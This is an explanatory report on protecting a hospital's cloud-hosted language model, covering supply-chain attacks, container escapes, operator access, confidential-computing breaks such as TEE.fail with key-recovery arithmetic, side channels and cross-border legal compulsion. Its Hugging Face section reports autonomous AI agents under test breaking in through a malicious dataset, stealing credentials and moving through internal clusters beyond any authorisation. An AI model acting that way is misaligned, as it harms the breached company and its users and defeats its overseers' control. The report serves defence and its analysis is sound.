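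A waiting period reduces that risk. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore packages less than, for example, three days old, which would have been long enough in this case. But the delay can be dangerous when the new version fixes a security flaw. Of the attacks CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 on flaws with a published working demonstration, 88% came within 48 hours of the demonstration. PyPI therefore advises developers to exempt security fixes from the delay, and some update tools do this by default.

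Waiting to install new packages also works partly because other people install them sooner. If everyone had waited three days, FutureSearch's machine wouldn't have crashed on the first morning. Researchers who scan new packages would still catch some malware, but perhaps more slowly.

Package maintainers can protect downstream users by not keeping a permanent publishing password. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, gives an approved build system a short-lived credential. LiteLLM's maintainers have begun moving to it and are separating security scans from the part of the system that publishes releases.

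### Containers, virtual machines and shared GPUs

Securing accounts and packages doesn't protect the hospital's data if another tenant can reach it through a shared machine. Containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines because they share the operating system's kernel, the central program that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel or in a privileged helper program can let an attacker in one container reach the others, whereas an attacker who takes over a virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor.

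Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, make separation harder. A program in a container needs access to the GPU's driver, which runs in the host's kernel, so the container's isolation has to be loosened to allow it. Operators can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which gives the clearest separation. They can also divide some GPUs in hardware, with separate memory for each part, or let several programs take turns. Sharing makes better use of an expensive chip, but more of the protection depends on software. The operator also has to clear the GPU's memory between tenants so that one can't read data left by another.

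Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a container escape flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to NVIDIA GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with high privileges. The helper accepted settings from the container, so a malicious container could make it run the attacker's code, which gave the attacker full control of the host.

On a service where several customers' containers share a machine, the attacker could then read, copy or change the other customers' data and models. Wiz, which sells cloud security, calls this a systemic risk because so many AI services use the toolkit. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a corrected version of the toolkit two months later. Administrators who couldn't update right away could turn off the optional feature that contained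 the flaw. As of 18 July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's public record.

The evidence therefore shows that customers could have attacked each other, but not that any did. But the flaw was at least the second of its kind in the toolkit, after one that Wiz disclosed in 2024. Wiz had also used similar flaws to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between customers, and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtual machines.

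The hospital already has that second barrier, because it rents a virtual machine. A container escape there would expose the hospital's own programs to each other but wouldn't by itself reach other tenants. The hospital would have to install NVIDIA's fix itself. On a managed platform, the operator would install the fix, and customers would have to trust that the operator had done so and that it kept them separated from each other.

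### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

Some security failures are entirely the operator's. In 2023 an intruder that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of government officials and others. When a user logs in, the login service issues a token, a short statement of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can create valid tokens for other users without knowing their passwords or going through the login page.

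The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's checks made the mail service accept it for organisations too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 people. The intruder took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and failed to retire it as planned. The company never established how the intruder got the key.

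Customers could not have prevented this intrusion, because the forged tokens bypassed the login that strong passwords, second factors and short-lived credentials protect. Customers could at best detect it. The State Department did so in June 2023 because it paid for detailed access logs and had written its own rule to flag unusual mailbox activity. Many other customers didn't have those logs, and Microsoft later made more of them available at no extra charge.

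The case is old and concerned email, but the hospital's cloud account also depends on the operator's login system. Someone with a similar key for that system could open the hospital's storage, including the weights and the patient letters.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs the best-known public site for sharing models and datasets, and the hospital could easily have downloaded its model there. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its own models, which it was testing at the time, were responsible.

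The agents entered through a dataset. Hugging Face uses programs called workers to automatically process the datasets that people upload. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a malicious dataset abused two ways of running code on them. A later forensic report, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes both more precisely. The first used a feature that lets a data file refer to contents stored in another file. The worker followed the reference to files on its own machine and returned their contents, including passwords, access tokens and its source code. The second used a template that the worker evaluated, which let the agents run code of their choice.

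The agents used the worker to gain control of the machine it ran on. They collected credentials for cloud services and for Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that run containers together), then used those credentials to enter several internal clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that once the agents could run code, they advanced mostly by using exposed credentials. LiteLLM's build system had the same weakness because it also ran outsiders' code where that code could read valuable passwords. The malicious dataset would probably have done far less damage if Hugging Face's worker had held no reusable credentials and had no route to the internal clusters.

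The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 recorded actions. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the agents could quickly make another attempt after each failure. Nearly two thirds of the actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, when fewer staff are usually at work, according to daily counts from the forensic report given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

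Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals from routine noise. Several signals together revealed the compromise, though none was decisive alone. The company then used a model on its own machines to reconstruct the attack from the logs in hours instead of days. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had also revoked the stolen credentials before OpenAI asked it to. Even so, the agents had moved through internal systems for a whole weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were too slow.

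The company found that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. On 16 July it was still checking whether they had reached customers' or partners' data. It found no evidence that they had changed public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its checks found its container images and published packages clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the agents couldn't have published one.

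Hugging Face closed the two entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. If the hospital had downloaded its model before 9 July, the breach couldn't have altered that copy. The hospital could check a later download by comparing the file's hash with one the developer had published elsewhere.

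## What the cloud operator can read and change

A cloud operator's own software runs underneath the hospital's virtual machine, so the operator doesn't have to steal credentials the way the agents that broke into Hugging Face did to move between its systems. How much this matters depends on what the operator would do with its access, and researchers usually make one of three assumptions about this.

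A trusted operator uses its access only to provide the service. The hospital then has to worry about outsiders, other tenants and individual employees who break the operator's rules.

An honest-but-curious operator runs every program as agreed but tries to learn whatever it can from the data on its machines. It could copy emails and drafts from memory, read the patient letters during fine-tuning and keep the finished weights. With the weights, it could run the assistant itself and try to extract more letters from it. The hospital would not notice, because the operator would not have changed anything. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, defend the assumption that operators are honest but curious on economic grounds, arguing that an operator depends on its customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. But that gives an operator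 no reason to avoid tampering that nobody would detect.

A hostile operator could also alter a dose in a draft, plant a backdoor by rewriting letters before the model is fine-tuned on them, or replace the model with a modified copy. An intruder who controls the operator's management systems has the same powers, and a court order could force an honest operator to use some of them.

### Access by staff and contractors

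A cloud operator's employees may misuse their access even if the company is honest. *MLQENABLER* (Zhou, Chen and Lei, 2026) separately lists the risk that employees with administrator rights will look at or steal customers' data. Operators limit this risk by approving access for short periods, logging it and requiring a second person's consent.

Some operators go further and remove the means of access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs its modern virtual machines on a system called Nitro, which it claims gives nobody at the company a way to read customer data on them. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design. Nitro is good protection against a curious technician but weaker against a hostile operator, because AWS builds and updates it, and a design review doesn't show a customer what is running on a particular machine today.

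Maintenance can involve people whom the customer has never heard of. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers, who had no security clearance, gave instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with clearances who entered the commands for them. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful command.

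Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems. Even if that is true, a person who dictates commands can do harm without it. ProPublica did not identify a theft through this arrangement. Within days, Microsoft announced that teams in China would no longer provide technical help for Defense Department cloud services. The announcement did not cover ordinary commercial customers, so a hospital would have to ask who maintains its machines and from where.

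### Following one key through a request

Whether holding the encryption keys stops a cloud operator from reading a customer's data depends on what is happening to the data. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Ordinary servers don't provide encryption in use, which would protect data while a processor works on it.

Suppose the hospital encrypts its weights with a 32-byte data key, then encrypts that key with a master key that it keeps in a device in its basement. At this stage, the operator's disk holds the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, and the operator can decrypt neither.

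When the assistant starts up, its model server sends the encrypted data key to the basement device, which decrypts the key and returns it over a secure connection. The master key never leaves the hospital, but the data key is now in the virtual machine's memory, where the server uses it to decrypt 140 GB of weights. The operator's hypervisor can ordinarily read that memory. The operator could copy the weights from there, or copy only the 32-byte data key and use it to decrypt the weights file on its own disk.

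Incoming email is exposed in the same way. It arrives over an encrypted connection, then the server decrypts it and converts it into tokens. The GPU multiplies the numbers representing those tokens by the weights to produce the draft, which the server encrypts before sending it to the clerk. Between the two encrypted connections, the email, the patient's record and the draft are all readable in memory.

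The server has to decrypt the data before computing on it, because arithmetic on numbers encrypted in the ordinary way gives wrong answers. If a weight is 3 and the hospital's input is 5, the right answer is 15. If the hospital hides the 5 by adding a secret 40, the operator multiplies 45 by 3 and gets 135. Subtracting the 40 leaves 95. To get 15, the hospital would have to subtract 3 × 40, which requires knowing the weight as well as the secret. Real ciphers scramble numbers much more thoroughly, so even that correction wouldn't work.

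Holding the master key still protects the files if someone steals a disk or finds an old backup, and it lets the hospital refuse to unlock the stored weights again. But the hospital can't take back a copy that someone made while the assistant was running. The protection is weaker if the master key is in the operator's own key service, because the operator's software then enforces the hospital's rules about who may use the key.

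### Isolated memory and signed measurements

Confidential computing is meant to add encryption for data in use. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. The form most useful to the hospital protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and decrypts data only inside the chip. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel system, SGX, protects single programs.

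NVIDIA extends the protection to GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU starts in a confidential mode and the system encrypts the link between processor and GPU. The system also encrypts the links between GPUs, which the hospital would need because its model is too large for a single 80 GB chip. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), however, the weights in the GPU's own memory are unencrypted, and the GPU relies on access controls to keep other software out, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation.

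Isolation alone would achieve little if the operator could put a modified model server inside the protected area. The hospital therefore needs attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which code it is running. It first prepares the software for its virtual machine and calculates a hash of it, which becomes the expected value. When the operator starts the machine, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement. The virtual machine then creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, one public and one private, and asks the processor for a signed quote:

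quote = Sign(measurement, hash of the machine's public key, nonce)

The nonce is a random number the hospital has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old quote. Including the public key stops the operator from passing on a genuine quote but substituting its own key.

The hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the chip's firmware is current. It checks a similar report from the GPU, then compares the measurement with the expected value. If every check passes, it encrypts the data key with the machine's public key and sends it. Only the software inside the protected machine can decrypt the key. If the operator has changed even one byte of the measured software, the measurement doesn't match and the hospital withholds the key. Holding your own keys protects data much better when you release them only to software you have checked.

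### Who still needs to be trusted

The hospital has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, who design the isolation, write the firmware and certify the keys that sign the quotes. If a chip maker certified a false key or lost control of its signing keys, an unprotected machine could look genuine.

The hospital also has to trust the author of the attested code. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the hospital's model server writes every email to an unencrypted log, the attestation will still succeed. Running the assistant inside a protected machine also doesn't make it harder to fool with a hostile email. On a managed service, the operator usually writes the attested code, so a correct measurement proves only that the operator is running the version it named. Customers can verify what that version does only if they or someone they trust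 can inspect the source code and rebuild it to get the same hash.

If the hospital leaves checking the quote to a service that the operator runs, a hostile operator can approve its own machine.

### What the protection costs in speed

Jain and colleagues cite studies that put the added delay at about 10% to 20%. In one of them, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% drop in tokens per second on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. With a delay of 10% to 20%, a draft that normally takes ten seconds would take about 11 or 12. The clerks would hardly notice, but a company with thousands of GPUs would have to buy significantly more of them.

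Running the whole model on a protected processor without a GPU would avoid having to trust NVIDIA, but *SpliTEE* (2026) found inference much slower on an Intel TDX processor than on a GPU.

### Three attacks with cheap hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of device | What the device does | Demonstrated effect |
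|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Records encrypted memory traffic | Theft of Intel SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory; also breaks AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted memory traffic | Forged SGX and TDX attestation; theft of signing keys from an AMD SEV-SNP machine |

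Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the first two devices at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, says the team's device cost less than 50 euros. Earlier research had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* device with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts.

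WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key stays the same. An attacker can therefore see when a value repeats without decrypting it, and can build a dictionary that matches known values to their ciphertexts. Intel's older chips for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but they protected at most 512 MB, while the server version supports up to a terabyte.

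Repetition is enough to steal a signing key. When the processor's software signs a quote, it picks a secret number k and processes it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a table. If the table has 16 entries, recognising the selected one reveals four bits, and 64 selections reveal a 256-bit number. In this signature scheme, the published signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

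s = k⁻¹ · (z + r·d) mod n

where z is the hash of the signed message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. An attacker who knows k can therefore calculate

d = r⁻¹ · (s·k − z) mod n

Chuang and colleagues stole a signing key by observing a single signing operation on a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. With the key, they could sign false attestation quotes for any computer. They also presented NVIDIA's attestation from another machine as their own and ran unprotected GPU workloads that still passed the checks.

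The attacker also needs control of the operating system kernel to steer the secret data to the memory module connected to the device. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts it at about 15. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

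The chip makers consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said an optional integrity mode on newer chips gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel also treated the third attack as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. According to the Ethereum forum post, AMD also considers TEE.fail out of scope and plans no firmware update.

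### When the suspect owns the building

Intel's position is reasonable if the hospital fears outsiders. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because someone has to install the device on the machine itself. An outsider would have to get past guards and locked server racks to install the $1,000 device.

But the guards work for the operator, so they can't be relied on to stop it from attacking its own servers. The operator can meet both conditions for TEE.fail without breaking in, because its technicians can open the server during routine maintenance and its administrators already control the host's kernel. A lone dishonest employee would have a harder time if the operator gives physical access and administrator rights to different people.

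A stolen attestation key also works on other machines. The operator could buy one server, extract its key in a laboratory, and start the hospital's virtual machine on unprotected hardware with a forged quote. The hospital would see a valid signature and release its data key.

Some customers now accept quotes only from particular processors known to be in secure places. Intel suggests that owners identify the platforms they control by their certificates, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines. This stops an attacker from using a key extracted from a server at home, but it does not protect against a hostile operator who vouches for its own machines. An independent inspector could vouch for them instead, but would have to ensure that nobody opened the servers afterwards.

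### Software attacks published in 2026

Two papers published in 2026 show that an attacker doesn't always need a device. In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) broke AMD SEV-SNP using only software the operator controls, namely the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD's design treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attack, unlike the interposer attacks.

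AMD processors contain a separate security processor, which sets up a table recording who may use each page of memory. The start-up firmware configures the routes that data take inside the chip. Schlüter and colleagues changed those routes so that the security processor's entries never reached the table. The security processor continued as if the entries had been written, and the hypervisor could then read and change the protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned a CVE. They didn't test Intel's equivalent because its checks are secret and undocumented, so the paper is no evidence that Intel's chips are safer.

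The other paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan.

These attacks show that the operator's honesty still matters under confidential computing. An administrator can read the hospital's memory remotely on an ordinary server, but reading it on a protected server requires installing hardware or tampering with firmware, which takes more skill and may leave evidence. A protected server therefore gives substantially better protection than an ordinary one against curious staff and intruders who reach the hypervisor, but a hospital that believes its operator is hostile shouldn't rely on it.

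### What packet sizes and timing reveal

The operator also runs the network, where encryption normally hides the contents of a message but not its length. Many assistants send their answers one token at a time. If each token travels in its own packet, an observer can subtract the fixed overhead and get the length of every token. "Malignant" has three more letters than "benign", so if each word is a single token, the packet's size shows which one the assistant wrote.

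In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained language models to guess answers from such sequences of token lengths. They reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and identified the topic of 55%. Sending several tokens together makes this harder but leaves other patterns in the traffic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or used packet sizes and timing to recognise conversations about a chosen sensitive topic on 28 language models. In a simulated mix with 10,000 other conversations for each target, the attack could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm for many of the models. Random padding, grouping tokens and adding false packets weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

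Confidential computing doesn't hide these patterns, because the operator sees the traffic after it leaves the protected machine. The hospital can easily hide some of them by having the assistant finish each draft, pad it to one of a few standard lengths and send it all at once, since the clerks don't need to watch it appear word by word. The operator would still see when each email arrived and when the assistant replied.

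### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In Paillier's scheme, from 1999, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers, and raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies the hidden number. An operator with weights 3 and 2 can therefore compute

Enc(a)³ · Enc(b)² = Enc(3a + 2b)

without learning a, b or the result. Only the hospital has the key to decrypt the answer.

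Running a language model requires more than weighted sums. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply hidden numbers together, but each operation adds noise to the ciphertext, and the computer must regularly run a computationally intensive step to reduce it. The computer must also use sums and products to approximate functions such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier system that took several hours to train a network of just four layers on an ordinary PC. Huang and colleagues consider the amount of computation prohibitive for large language models.

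In its basic form, homomorphic encryption hides the hospital's emails and drafts from a curious operator, but not the weights, which the operator uses unencrypted. Encrypting the weights as well would take even more computation. A hostile operator could also run a different calculation from the one the hospital requested. It couldn't read the answer but could make it wrong, and the hospital would need an additional proof of correct calculation to detect that. The great advantage over confidential computing is that secrecy depends on mathematics and a key kept at the hospital, so opening the server reveals nothing about the emails.

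### Splitting the model with Talaria

Huang and colleagues' system, Talaria, divides the work between a protected virtual machine, which handles readable text, and an ordinary GPU, which holds the weights. It suits cases where a customer wants to hide the prompts and answers, and the model's owner wants to hide the weights from the customer.

Let E be the numbers that represent the text and W a matrix of weights. The protected machine adds a random mask M, and the GPU calculates

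(E + M)W = EW + MW

The protected machine then subtracts MW to get the correct result, just as subtracting 3 × 40 corrected the earlier example. It doesn't have W, so during set-up it sends the GPU a base matrix B with m rows and gets BW back. For each token, it makes a new mask, M = PB, by mixing the rows of B with secret random numbers P. It can then calculate MW as P(BW).

In tests on patient notes, an existing attack recovered 98.6% of the prompt's tokens from unprotected calculations and 1.5% with Talaria. Cape, an earlier defence that adds noise to prompts, left 84.1% recoverable. Talaria's answers were identical to the original model's. It was also faster than two other designs based on confidential virtual machines. Like Talaria, those designs can't process the prompts of several customers together, which slows them all down.

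The protocol protects E less well than the low recovery rate suggests. To hide the weights, the protocol gives B fewer rows than E has columns, and the operator knows B. Suppose E is (5, 2, 7), B is the single row (1, 1, 0) and the secret multiplier is 40. The GPU receives (45, 42, 7). Without knowing the multiplier, the operator can tell that E's third number is 7 and that its first exceeds its second by 3. In general, if E has d columns and B has m independent rows, d − m combinations of the numbers in each row of E stay unmasked. An operator that knows the model could calculate the same combinations for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match.

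Huang and colleagues warn in their appendix that masks confined to a known smaller space leak information in this way, and that masks must fill the whole space. Their protocol doesn't meet that condition. Giving B as many independent rows as E has columns would fix the leak, but then anyone who could read B and BW could calculate the weights. None of the three attacks they tested was designed to exploit this leak. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that the danger is real by breaking the protection of model weights in one kind of system that builds its masks from a small fixed set. *SpliTEE* also sends masked data to the GPU, but relies on differentially private noise.

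Talaria does not cover hostile operators or physical attacks. It also suits the hospital poorly, because the operator could read the fine-tuned weights on its GPU and try to extract patient letters from them.

### Shuffling weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM addresses a narrower threat, in which someone copies the GPU's raw memory. Software normally places a model's weights in long, orderly stretches of that memory, so the model can be reassembled from the copy. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB pages across the memory. It also fills the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

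Without the CloakLM defence, researchers copied GPU memory and rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. That is 32 pages of memory, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. The traffic CloakLM adds raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The researchers also tested a defence against a device that records traffic on the link, but they simulated the device in software.

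CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers in the main tests. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, or roughly two and a half minutes for the hospital's model. Shuffling added about 1.5 seconds per GPU. These delays are small, but the weights are still unencrypted and only their order is secret. Jain and colleagues say they aim to raise an attacker's costs.

The defence also assumes that the hypervisor is trustworthy, so it does not protect against an operator that controls the hypervisor. It is meant to stop neighbouring tenants, other machines on the network and people who tap the hardware, none of whom know where the software put each page.

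The tests didn't cover an attacker who uses the public model that the hospital started from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the attacker could download that model, match each shuffled page to its closest match there and put the pages back in order without trying the possible arrangements.

### Which methods work under which assumption

For the hospital's rented machine, the methods compare as follows.

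| Method | Trusted operator | Curious operator | Hostile operator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Keeps outsiders from reading traffic | No protection on the server | No protection on the server | Very small |
| Encryption at rest with the hospital's own master key | Protects stolen disks and backups | Hides stored files until the assistant runs | Same, but the operator can delete or damage files | Running a key device |
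| Limits on staff access | Reduce mistakes and theft by employees | Depend on the operator's own enforcement | None | Slower maintenance |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Limits damage from dishonest staff and intruders | Hides data in use, but not traffic patterns | Raises the cost of an attack; researchers have broken it | About 4–20% in speed |
| Padding and delayed sending | Hide most patterns from eavesdroppers | Hide most patterns; useful only with protected memory | Same | Extra data and a short wait |
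| Homomorphic encryption | Rarely worth the cost | Hides emails and drafts | Hides them, but answers may be wrong | Prohibitive for large models |
| Talaria | Little added benefit | Meant to hide prompts and answers, but the masks leak; weights exposed | None | Slower answers, a protected machine |
| CloakLM | Hinders neighbours and hardware taps | None if the operator reads memory through the hypervisor | None | About 1.1 seconds per GB at loading |

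## Which governments can compel the operator

A court can order an honest operator to use the access that a dishonest one would abuse. Which courts can do this to the hospital's operator depends on four facts that people often confuse: where the data is stored, who operates the machines, who owns the operator, and which countries have jurisdiction over the operator.

Suppose the hospital is in Germany. Its data is stored in Frankfurt, so German police can get a warrant and go to the building. The US company's European subsidiary runs the machines, with remote help from engineers in other countries. The US parent owns the subsidiary, can replace its directors and writes the software it runs. German courts have power over the subsidiary because it does business in Germany, and US courts have power over the parent because it is a US company.

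A promise of data residency covers only where the data is stored. If the operator moved the data from Frankfurt to Paris, French police, rather than German police, could go to the building, but US courts would have the same power over the operator's parent company as before.

### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant ordering Microsoft to hand over emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft supplied the account records it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when providers must disclose customers' data, did not apply abroad. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could use a computer in the United States to retrieve the emails, so the disclosure would happen there.

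An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month, and the government obtained a new warrant under it. The Court then dismissed the case as moot, so it never decided which side was right about the older law.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act settled the matter in the US government's favour. It requires providers to produce information in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it, as Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* explains.

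"Control" is the broadest of these terms. In other disputes, US courts have applied it to documents a company has a legal right to obtain, and some have included documents it can obtain in practice. A parent company that can log in to its subsidiary's servers, or tell the subsidiary's staff to send a copy, probably controls the hospital's letters.

Under the Act, investigators order the operator to hand over data rather than searching its machines themselves. To get the content of emails, they normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They can get records about an account, such as login times, more easily. The operator's lawyers check the order, and the operator either complies or challenges it. A court can also forbid the operator to tell the hospital about the order.

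The Act gives providers one specific ground for a challenge. The customer must be neither a US citizen or resident nor living in the United States, and disclosure must risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but had not concluded it by 2025. Without an agreement, the operator would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which courts weigh a conflict with foreign law. Judges have much more discretion under comity, so the result is harder to predict.

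The Act also gives US authorities no new power to make a provider decrypt data, and it gives US courts no power over companies with no relevant connection to the United States. But it can apply to foreign companies, so a European provider that does enough business in the country may have to obey a US order.

Other governments claim similar powers. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider that serves EU customers to produce data wherever it is stored. In 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud to give data from servers outside Canada to Canadian police. The US law matters more in practice because so many customers use US providers. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European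 cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

### Orders from intelligence agencies

The hospital's data has more protection from criminal warrants than from Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government require providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence. The target doesn't have to be suspected of a crime. A foreign minister's correspondence with the hospital could qualify, while an ordinary patient's letters would rarely be of interest. Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702 for limited periods, and the 2024 renewal extended it until April 2026.

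A special court approves the general categories of intelligence and the procedures for a year at a time, but not each target. A provider can challenge an order before that court, but the target normally never learns of the order. US agencies also intercept data abroad under Executive Order 12333, which gives them no power to compel a company.

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of these intelligence powers. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework replaced it in 2023. The European Commission says the framework deals with data transfers but doesn't remove concerns about depending on foreign providers.

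### When European law forbids what a US court orders

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article still allows transfers on other lawful grounds. A foreign demand isn't sufficient grounds by itself, according to Biometric Update's account of guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

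The hospital's case may not fall under Article 48. If a US court orders the parent to produce the letters and the parent asks its European subsidiary for them, the request to the subsidiary comes from its owner rather than a court. The board considers this situation outside the article's specific scope, but the subsidiary must still follow the GDPR's other rules on processing and transferring data. Breaking the transfer rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

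The EU Data Act has a similar rule for non-personal data. Most of the Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to the European Parliament (2025). Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate measures against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to set out its reasons and proportionality, allows a court to review the provider's objection, and empowers that court to take account of interests that EU law protects. The provider must normally tell its customer before complying, with an exception for law enforcement.

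It is unclear whether the Data Act or the GDPR covers the assistant's weights. The weights are only numbers, which suggests that the Data Act applies. But an attacker can sometimes recover training text from a model, and the data protection board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. The hospital should therefore assume that the GDPR applies to its fine-tuned weights.

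Neither European rule physically prevents a transfer. When the two legal systems conflict, the operator has to choose which penalty to risk, and the hospital may never learn of the decision.

### Whether a US-owned provider can offer sovereign hosting

Critics of US cloud companies often say that a US-owned provider can't offer sovereign hosting. Their argument has five premises, some much stronger than others.

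Under a strict definition, hosting is sovereign only if no foreign state can force the operator to disclose a customer's data. Sellers often use the word more loosely. If "sovereign" means only that the data and staff are in Europe, a US company can offer sovereign hosting.

The next premise, that US courts can give orders to a US parent company, is hard to dispute.

The argument also depends on the parent controlling what its European subsidiary holds. The parent probably has that control in an ordinary European region, but US companies now sell services designed to weaken it. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* describes the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which stores data only in Europe and keeps it separate from Amazon's other regions. The subsidiary's directors could refuse an instruction that breaks European law, but the parent can replace them, and it also writes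 the software. No US court is publicly known to have ruled on such an arrangement.

The operator must also be able to read the data. If the hospital keeps its own keys and releases them only to confidential computing hardware, an order may produce only encrypted files, though this protection has limits against an operator determined to break it.

The last premise is that the provider would obey. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French agreement. He added that this had never happened. Microsoft says it challenges requests it considers unfounded, but those challenges can fail.

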